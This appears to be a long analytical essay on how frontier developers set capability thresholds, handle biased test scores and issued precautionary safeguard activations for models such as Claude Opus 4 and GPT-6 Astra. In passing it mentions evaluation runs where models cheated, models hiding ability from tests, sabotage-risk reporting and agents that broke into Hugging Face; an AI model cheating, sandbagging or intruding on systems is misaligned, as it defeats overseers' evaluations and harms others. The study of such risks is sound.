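Philosophers of science have long debated whether the consequences of being wrong may influence how a scientist handles evidence. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

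Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Their job is to assign probabilities, which people facing a decision can combine with how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit both, but they can use the same probability. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who states a probability has still accepted a hypothesis about its value. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it.

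For capability tests, Jeffrey's division of labour amounts to the 40.7 rule, under which the tester reports an unbiased score and its error, and the consequences of mistakes matter only when the developer sets the trigger. It also explains why one inflated score cannot serve both monitoring and withholding. But testers make many choices before there is a score to report, and Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of mistakes are a legitimate consideration in those choices too. One of her cases was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times reported different numbers of tumours, because some of the slides were ambiguous. Someone has to classify those slides, and treating them as cancer will produce more false positives, while treating them as harmless will produce more false negatives.

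METR's cheating runs resemble the ambiguous slides, because METR had to count them somehow and no rule was neutral. Douglas's argument allows a tester to consider the consequences of errors in such a case, but it doesn't justify adding 10 points to every score. Choices about ambiguous runs can change a result only within the range the ambiguity allows, and a tester can publish the result each choice would have produced, as METR did. In later work, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not stand in for evidence. A tester who reports 45 because it is safer, when the evidence supports 35, is using values in place of evidence.

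### Reporting a range

The simplest way to follow Jeffrey's advice is to report a range instead of a single score. Anterola and colleagues recommend this for their network attack test, where 2 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. The developer must then decide which part of the range to compare with the threshold. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, say that a developer may check whether either the average uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold.

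The two checks imply very different values. The table uses the same example, with a threshold of 50, a standard deviation of 4 and a flat prior.

| The developer acts when | Trigger score | Break-even probability implied | Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower end of a 95% interval reaches 50 | 57.8 | 97.5% | 0.03 |
| The score itself reaches 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
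| The upper end of a 95% interval reaches 50 | 42.2 | 2.5% | 39 |
| The upper end of a 98% interval reaches 50 | 40.7 | 1% | 99 |
| The upper end of a 99.8% interval reaches 50 | 37.6 | 0.1% | 999 |

Comparing the score itself with the threshold treats a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone believes. Using the upper end of the usual 95% interval instead treats a missed danger as 39 times as bad, and developers who do this out of habit have made a value judgement without noticing.

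If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend testing a larger sample, but this reduces only random error. Four times as many runs would halve the standard deviation to 2 and leave a hidden inflation of 10 unchanged, so the developer would have a narrower range around the wrong number and more confidence in it.

### Alert levels below the threshold

A developer can also set an alert level, a score below the trigger that requires a less demanding response than activating all the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that other industries often use several limits in this way. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators typically have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they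 are worth. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a company to run deeper tests or notify its board or a regulator.

An alert level can also allow for the time a developer needs to prepare. If models gain 2 points a month on the test and the safeguards take three months to build, the developer should start building them at a score of about 34.7, which is 6 points below the trigger of 40.7. Inflating scores by 10 points would set off the alert five months too early.

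Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways such a buffer can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so the ability arrives before the next scheduled test. Or the two may arrive together, for instance because a single improvement in technique raises both, leaving no warning. More frequent testing helps with a small gap, but neither it nor inflated scores help much if the warning sign was the wrong one to watch.

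### A cheap screen and a confirming test

A developer can reduce false alarms without waiting for certainty by running two tests in sequence. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with a public benchmark, which is quick and cheap but inaccurate, and bringing in experts for intensive testing only if the model scores high.

Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous. The cheap screen flags 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. The confirming test also flags 95% of the dangerous models it is given, but only 5% of the harmless ones. The table gives the average results per 100 models, assuming the two tests make independent mistakes. The losses count a false alarm as 1 and exclude the cost of the tests.

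| | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total loss if a missed danger costs 99 | Total loss if it costs 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 19.6 | 0.10 | 29.5 | 119.5 |
| Screen, then confirming test | 1.0 | 0.20 | 20.3 | 195.8 |

The confirming test removes almost all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous models that the screen had caught. If a miss costs as much as 99 false alarms, the test is worth using as long as each of the 21.5 confirming tests costs less than about 0.43 of a false alarm. If a miss costs as much as 999 false alarms, the test is not worth using, and the developer should keep safeguards on every flagged model until it has a better confirming test. The answer changes when a miss costs as much as about 196 false alarms.

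A developer can reasonably let the screen err high if it knows roughly how often this happens, because the confirming test will catch most of the mistakes. It has no such protection if the confirming test errs high. The second test also adds little unless the two fail for different reasons, since leaked answers could inflate both scores or the model could hide its ability in both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* implies that the confirming stage needs a more discerning evaluator as well as more hours.

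At least one company plans to test in this order. Stelling and colleagues quote its framework, under which in-depth tests follow if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The company commits to using fine-tuning, better prompts and tools in the in-depth tests to avoid underestimating the model, but makes no such commitment for the preliminary ones. The preliminary tests seem to need these methods more, because a screen with weak elicitation gives scores that are too low, and no later test will catch a dangerous model that the screen has cleared.

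### What recent papers recommend

Raman and colleagues build caution into the threshold. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, set where a model gives a "substantial" increase in risk to leave some margin before a "severe" one. Anthropic had defined its red line for biological and similar weapons in terms of human expertise. For models with openly available weights, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to that level, because users can remove the safeguards.

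They want tests sensitive enough to detect small increases in ability, not inflated tests, and they warn against punishing developers who run them in good faith. A detectable increase should lead to a closer look, but should not by itself count as intolerable. If every small positive result triggered expensive safeguards, developers would have an incentive to use less sensitive tests, which is a strong practical reason to keep the measurement separate from the precaution.

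Their advice could still lead a developer to count its precaution twice. Suppose severe harm begins at an ability of about 60, but this estimate has a standard deviation of 3. A cautious developer might move the threshold down by 2.326 × 3, to 53, and then subtract the usual 9.3 points for measurement error, which gives a trigger of 43.7. But the two errors are unlikely to be extreme at the same time. Together they have a standard deviation of 5, so a 1% break-even probability requires a trigger of only 48.4. With two separate margins, the developer would act when the chance that the model has reached the harmful level is only about 0.06%. Developers should combine different uncertainties first and then calculate a single margin.

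Raman and colleagues also hold that no benefit could justify failing to take reasonable steps against intolerable risks, though they accept trade-offs at lower levels of risk. If no drawback can count against a safety margin, nothing limits its size. Koessler and colleagues instead say that whoever sets the threshold must make a value judgement about the ratio of missed dangers to false alarms, and that margins should be larger for irreversible harms. Dutch nuclear rules, for example, make this kind of judgement explicit in a formula that anyone can dispute, with extra caution about large accidents. They allow a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for accidents that kill 100.

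Anterola and colleagues base their misuse thresholds on expected harm. Their estimate for cyberattacks errs high because it leaves out AI's help to defenders, and they give the size of the effect. About 73% of their central figure of $67.9 billion a year comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI already helps defenders most. If defenders offset half of that part, the total falls to $43.1 billion, and if they offset all of it, to about $18 billion. Both figures are still far above the $1 billion reference. Because they disclose the bias, a reader who thinks the estimate too pessimistic can correct it and see that the conclusion holds.

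Anterola and colleagues' trigger for cyberattacks does not depend on these sums. They propose several levels. A model reaches the lowest when it completes the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, with fixed tools and a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues set the lowest level at any success rate above zero because a specific figure such as 5% would be easier to dispute.

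The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from triggering it. This requirement has no effect with the interval used, because a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore trigger the rule 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50. The rule is also unusually vulnerable to upward bias, because one success through cheating or a leaked solution would be enough to trigger it.

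For biological weapons they can offer only a target for a future rule, which would trigger when a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. If that means acting once 10% of simulations exceed the limit, the implied break-even probability is 10%, and the rule treats a missed danger as only nine times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is surprisingly low for the worst harm on their list, and they do not defend it. A developer that adopted the rule should choose the percentile from its own estimate of the ratio.

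Anterola and colleagues' threshold for AI research requires progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's models were improving at 2.66 times the earlier rate when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. They call the threshold conservative because it measures only progress made before the new model could contribute, so a company that crosses it has almost certainly accelerated. Raman and colleagues use the same word for thresholds low enough to prompt action before the danger is certain. A company that promises "conservative" thresholds therefore has not made clear whether it will err towards false alarms or missed dangers.

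## Developers' records: safeguards activated as a precaution, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI activated the safeguards for a capability threshold at least five times without having established that the model had reached it. OpenAI later concluded that one of the five models, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the threshold. The other four cases remain unresolved, so anywhere from zero to four of the five could be false alarms. Almost all public information about these decisions comes from the two companies.

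### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

At the time, Anthropic's framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models, and ASL-3 added protection against persistent misuse and against theft of the weights by skilled attackers who lack a state's resources. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply ASL-3 if it had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

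Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the capability threshold not to need stronger protections, though the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that after that launch the company decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it expected to learn by running them. An overstated test score therefore probably did not cause this activation, and at most the scores removed a reason to cancel it.

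Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic assessed alongside it, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it activated them as a precaution.

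The safeguards largely followed the plans Anthropic published in October 2024, though at first the safety classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people who reported jailbreaks. It used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems where the weights are stored, because the files are so large that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. The company expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests.

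Nine months later, Anthropic still could not say whether the model had needed the safeguards. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The large laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

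### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks with software tools. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met this definition, but would treat the agent as High.

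The argument was that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and that, although each recent gain looked minor, enough minor gains would eventually carry a model across. This is sensible, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one can pass a threshold without ever seeing a large step. But the argument cannot be used to tell which model crosses the threshold, and it would have supported the same decision one model earlier or later.

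The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It scored highest of the models OpenAI compared at finding faults in laboratory procedures, but still below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, found that it performed about as well as the older model o3 except on tasks that required combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

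SecureBio had picked those ten because they required searching the literature and o3 usually got them wrong. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The gain was probably real, but ten questions chosen this way cannot show how large it was across biology.

Scores within one set of tests also erred in both directions. The agent scored below o3 on two of SecureBio's question sets, but those scores understated its knowledge because it had begun to answer after one short burst of reasoning, about 15 seconds, instead of a long chain of searches. o3's score on the laboratory procedures had been too high. OpenAI had earlier reported 43%, just above the median scientist's 42%, but o3 fell below that median after OpenAI did more to remove contamination from the test.

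OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to use the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it would mostly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, and that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. Some of its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The threshold concerns help to novices, so this evidence suggests the agent was probably still below it. But OpenAI's analysis of how attacks might happen also included direct help to experts, which the threshold did not cover and the company wanted to block, so the safeguards could have been worth having even if the alarm was false.

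OpenAI trained its agent to refuse help with weapons and ran a two-stage automatic monitor over all of the agent's traffic. It also banned users who sought such help and planned trusted access for biodefence and life science researchers. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who said that nobody could be sure the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". This is a break-even argument, though it gives no figures.

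A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* repeated the claim almost word for word for the reasoning version of GPT-5, with even weaker evidence of a gain. OpenAI published SecureBio's finding that the model was broadly similar to o3, scoring 41.4% on virology questions compared with o3's 42.0%, and 47.6% on the hardest biology set compared with o3's 44.1%. OpenAI had not classed o3 as High, so either o3 should have had the same safeguards or OpenAI was now applying them by default to every new top model. By February 2026 it was treating the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology, though it had published no finding that any of these models could help a novice.

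### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI gave notice of its next precaution in December 2025, two months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Axios reported the warning in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI defines High in cybersecurity as removing the existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

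OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided. OpenAI found that past attacks that caused severe harm had each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It assigned a test to each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability threshold but could not rule it out.

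OpenAI acknowledged that its tests were easier than real attacks. The hacking puzzles have a solution path set in advance, the test of consistency covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders and less clutter than a real one. The company therefore called excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient". If so, the tests are a screen that can rule out a dangerous capability but not confirm it. OpenAI published no confirming test for this model and kept the safeguards on, which is the right choice if a developer thinks a missed danger is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

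The margin may also have been thin. The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the test OpenAI assigned to that skill, it scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, and chance alone would often produce a gap that size. OpenAI's leadership and internal safety group also considered other evidence, so this difference may not have decided the matter. Still, OpenAI activated safeguards for the new model that it had not activated for GPT-5.2-Codex, even though the new model was hardly better on two of the three tests.

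OpenAI also disclosed that it deliberately biases its biology test scores upward when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, by counting refusals to answer as successes. One earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave only a safe partial answer to 30% of the questions on one test. If such a model got 60% of the remaining questions right, it would score 42% with refusals counted as failures and 72% with them counted as successes, and its real knowledge would lie somewhere between. The rule guards against underestimating a model whose safety training hides what it knows. Testing a version without that training, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, is more accurate.

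In March, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that a general-purpose model would also have these safeguards. By August the company described its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at the High level, and no longer said it could not be certain. It gave no new evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, so it remains unclear whether that model reached the High level, although later models have overtaken it.

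### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Five days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic took a precaution without declaring that its model had reached a threshold. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's framework required the company to make a positive case that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all this work, but it did not want to rely only on the subjective assessments behind that decision. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

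Responding to weak evidence with a report takes little effort, and Anthropic could write this one without claiming more than it knew. The alarm is now moot because Anthropic replaced its framework two weeks later, removing both the threshold and the duty to make a positive case.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. It was the company's first such claim about Critical, its top level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or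 if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with its Astra model that did not meet its new security requirements. It isolated the testing environments, restricted network access, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered news of the delay.

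On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer, and in the operating system it raised an ordinary user's access to full control.

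OpenAI's handling of upward bias was the best in any of the cases. It suspected that a score was inflated, replaced the test, and found that the result held. The unreported flaws are especially strong evidence, since the model could hardly have memorised solutions that nobody had published. The evidence still falls somewhat short of the definition, which refers to many critical systems. OpenAI described expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system, and said that its investigation as a whole had persuaded it. But the gap is much smaller than in the other four cases.

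OpenAI responded to the alarm by delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that did not involve Astra, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. The two responses overlapped and shared many controls, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the disruption the alarm caused. When it announced the release, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards would initially get in users' way more than it intended.

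### How the cases ended

The table sets out the five activations, with Claude Opus 4.6 added for comparison.

| Model and date | Threshold in doubt | The developer's claim at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | Had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards | Never settled |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | Never settled |
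| GPT-5 (reasoning version), August 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | Never settled |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Never settled for this model |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Confirmed by OpenAI after 25 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not reached, but hard to rule out | No alarm; Anthropic removed the threshold |

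One alarm has been confirmed and none withdrawn, but this is limited evidence that the alarms were accurate, because alarms are much harder to withdraw than to confirm. A single convincing success can confirm an alarm, while withdrawing one requires evidence that the model lacks the ability. Cyber alarms are also easier to test than biological ones. OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in a laboratory without harming anyone, but nobody can ethically let a novice build a biological weapon, so testers use harmless substitutes and argue about what the results mean. I therefore expect cyber alarms to be confirmed quite often, and biological alarms to stay open whether they were true or false.

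The four open cases are also not fully independent. The two OpenAI decisions in biology came a month apart, used nearly the same wording, and concerned models that testers rated close to o3, so if one was a false alarm, the other probably was too.

### What it would take to lift a precaution

In their accounts of these cases, neither company reports lifting a precaution. Anthropic was still running and improving its ASL-3 protections in February 2026, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since GPT-5.3-Codex.

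Anthropic said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The statement did not commit the company to doing so or specify a test or date. Meeting the condition would also be difficult, because the framework asked for evidence that a model was well below the threshold, and this cannot be shown for a model that passes most of the quick tests. By the time a slower study had cleared Opus 4, its successors would be stronger and would need the same classifiers, so the company would save only the cost of running them on an old model.

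In principle, OpenAI's three cyber tests offer a simpler way to show that a model doesn't need precautionary safeguards, because OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for High capability. A model that failed any one of them would be below the threshold, as earlier models were. But each new top model tends to do better on these tests than the last, so the tests are mostly useful for this with smaller models.

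A company can also end an alarm by changing the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. The revision may well have been an improvement, but changing a threshold can also change which side of it a model falls on without anyone learning more about what the model can do.

Companies do loosen parts of a precaution by exempting vetted users, retraining classifiers that block too much, and widening access as they gain confidence. This is often the better course, because it removes a burden without requiring anyone to prove that the alarm was false. For the safeguards that remain, a developer could name in advance the trial result that would lead it to remove them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could have said how small the advantage to novices from using the model would have to be in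 a laboratory trial. Without such a commitment, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place for as long as the company can afford them.

### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the third version of its framework on 24 February 2026. When it wrote the earlier versions, it had assumed that it would be able to recognise when a model crossed a threshold. It would then add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong case for either low or high risk. It had acted anyway, as a precaution, but because it was uncertain itself, it had little evidence with which to persuade others.

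The most disputed change concerned Anthropic's commitment to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had always qualified this commitment. The first version of the policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The third version drops the commitment and splits the safeguards into those that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do and those that it recommends to the whole industry. ASL-3 is in the first group, and protection of model weights against theft by states is now in the second. An update in April 2026 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

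Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", so the cost of that precaution, the only one it had taken, was apparently not among the reasons for replacing its old framework. Its concern was the next level, where the old framework seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching that level within two years, and that he saw no way to meet the requirement in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure not to declare that level reached, since doing so could have been "extremely damaging to the company", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

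Part of this reasoning follows from the break-even rule, since evidence strong enough to justify classifiers may be too weak to justify halting a company for years. But the rule still implies that strong enough evidence would justify a halt, and the new framework sets no level of evidence at which Anthropic must pause. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to view the rewrite more positively, make the related objection that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk and still defends a release will not. They accept the change because they think the alternatives were worse. Keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

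Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delay of Astra six months later is weak evidence against this prediction, since it lasted only weeks and coincided with the response to a real break-in. In September OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of that decision as a reason for common standards. Both companies have thus concluded that burdensome precautions need rules that bind their rivals too.

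OpenAI's November proposal would also change what a threshold measures. OpenAI suggests starting with whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and including perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, among the common metrics. Perplexity is much easier to measure consistently than the ability to help a novice, but it is a weaker indicator of any particular danger. Companies would therefore argue less about whether a model had crossed the threshold and more about where the threshold should be.

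The rewrite has its clearest effect at Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is close to METR's November 2026 estimate. Under the old framework, crossing it would have required protections that the company did not expect to achieve. Under the new one, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments. A false alarm there would now impose very little burden on the company, though a correct alarm would not add much protection either.

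### Developers as their own judges

The companies chose most of the tests in these cases, interpreted the results, and decided how much to publish. OpenAI set the three cyber tests and the pass marks that GPT-5.3-Codex met. For ChatGPT agent, it released a summary of its internal safeguards report, and Anthropic withheld the weapons scenarios it worried about most, in case they encouraged someone. Both had good reasons to withhold material, but no outsider can repeat their assessments. The outside experts also overlapped, since SecureBio tested models for OpenAI and was among the organisations Anthropic consulted on how an attack might unfold.

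Announcing a precaution also affects a company's interests. It can be good publicity when the safeguards cause little disruption. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to others. Saying that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability to customers. When a declaration would force a pause, the company has an incentive not to make it, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic shows. The public record may therefore overrepresent alarms that caused little disruption. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI declared its highest cyber level and accepted a delay.

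Missed dangers are even harder to find in this record, because a company that wrongly clears a model has nothing to announce. The places to look are the published clearances, such as those of GPT-5.2-Codex on consistency and Claude Opus 4.6 on research work. Both were close calls that the developer decided alone. Under its new framework, Anthropic promises outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and when it published the framework, it said that none of its models yet required such review.

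## Trials and later tests: were the alarms false?

To show that Claude Opus 4 set off a false alarm, researchers would have to measure how much it helps the people Anthropic's threshold describes, those with a basic scientific education such as an undergraduate degree, and find that the help is too small to matter. A good trial would recruit such people and give half of them only the internet and the other half the internet plus Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards off. The researchers would decide beforehand how much uplift counts as significant and recruit enough participants for a small measured effect to be good evidence of a small real one.

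Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that studies rarely make these choices in the same way. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, fixed the choices in advance. For biological weapons, it defined novices as people who have taken at least one relevant college course but have not finished a degree in the subject, which leaves out the biology graduates whom Anthropic's threshold covers. Participants planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some using a model and some using only public tools, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. On one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for all four kinds of weapon, but the team confirmed a material advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons. A developer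 that judged by the quality of the instructions would have raised four alarms, but the comparison with public tools supports only one.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

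| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Under limits Anthropic had set, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

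That was a fair reading of such a small trial. Scores within each group varied by about 13 points either way. If that figure is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been above 2.8. The trial also could not have shown that the model was over the upper limit, because with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times.

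The scores are marks on a rubric, so a plan that scores 63% is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%. Every participant made critical failures, although Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. Results from other tests of Opus 4 were mixed. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27, but on one of two longer virology tasks it scored 0.83, above the 0.8 Anthropic treated as a sign of danger.

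Few other alarms had even this much evidence behind them. In July 2025, the month OpenAI applied its precaution to ChatGPT agent, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

A written plan does not show whether anyone can carry it out. Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and saw no uplift. The internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

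*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The Forum and another funder each had one representative on the advisory board, but they had no authority over the study's design.

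The trial is unusually relevant to the alarms of 2025. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, with the safety classifiers off. Most participants (82%) were studying or had studied science or engineering. They could switch between models, so the trial measures the combined help they got from all the models. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of a core sequence of three tasks as their main outcome.

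| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 77 | 76 |
| Finished the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Finished the easiest of the three core tasks | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. On the easiest task, the difference could plausibly be due to chance in the full sample (*P* = 0.059), but it was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 90% of sessions (80% versus 63%).

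### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI access cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

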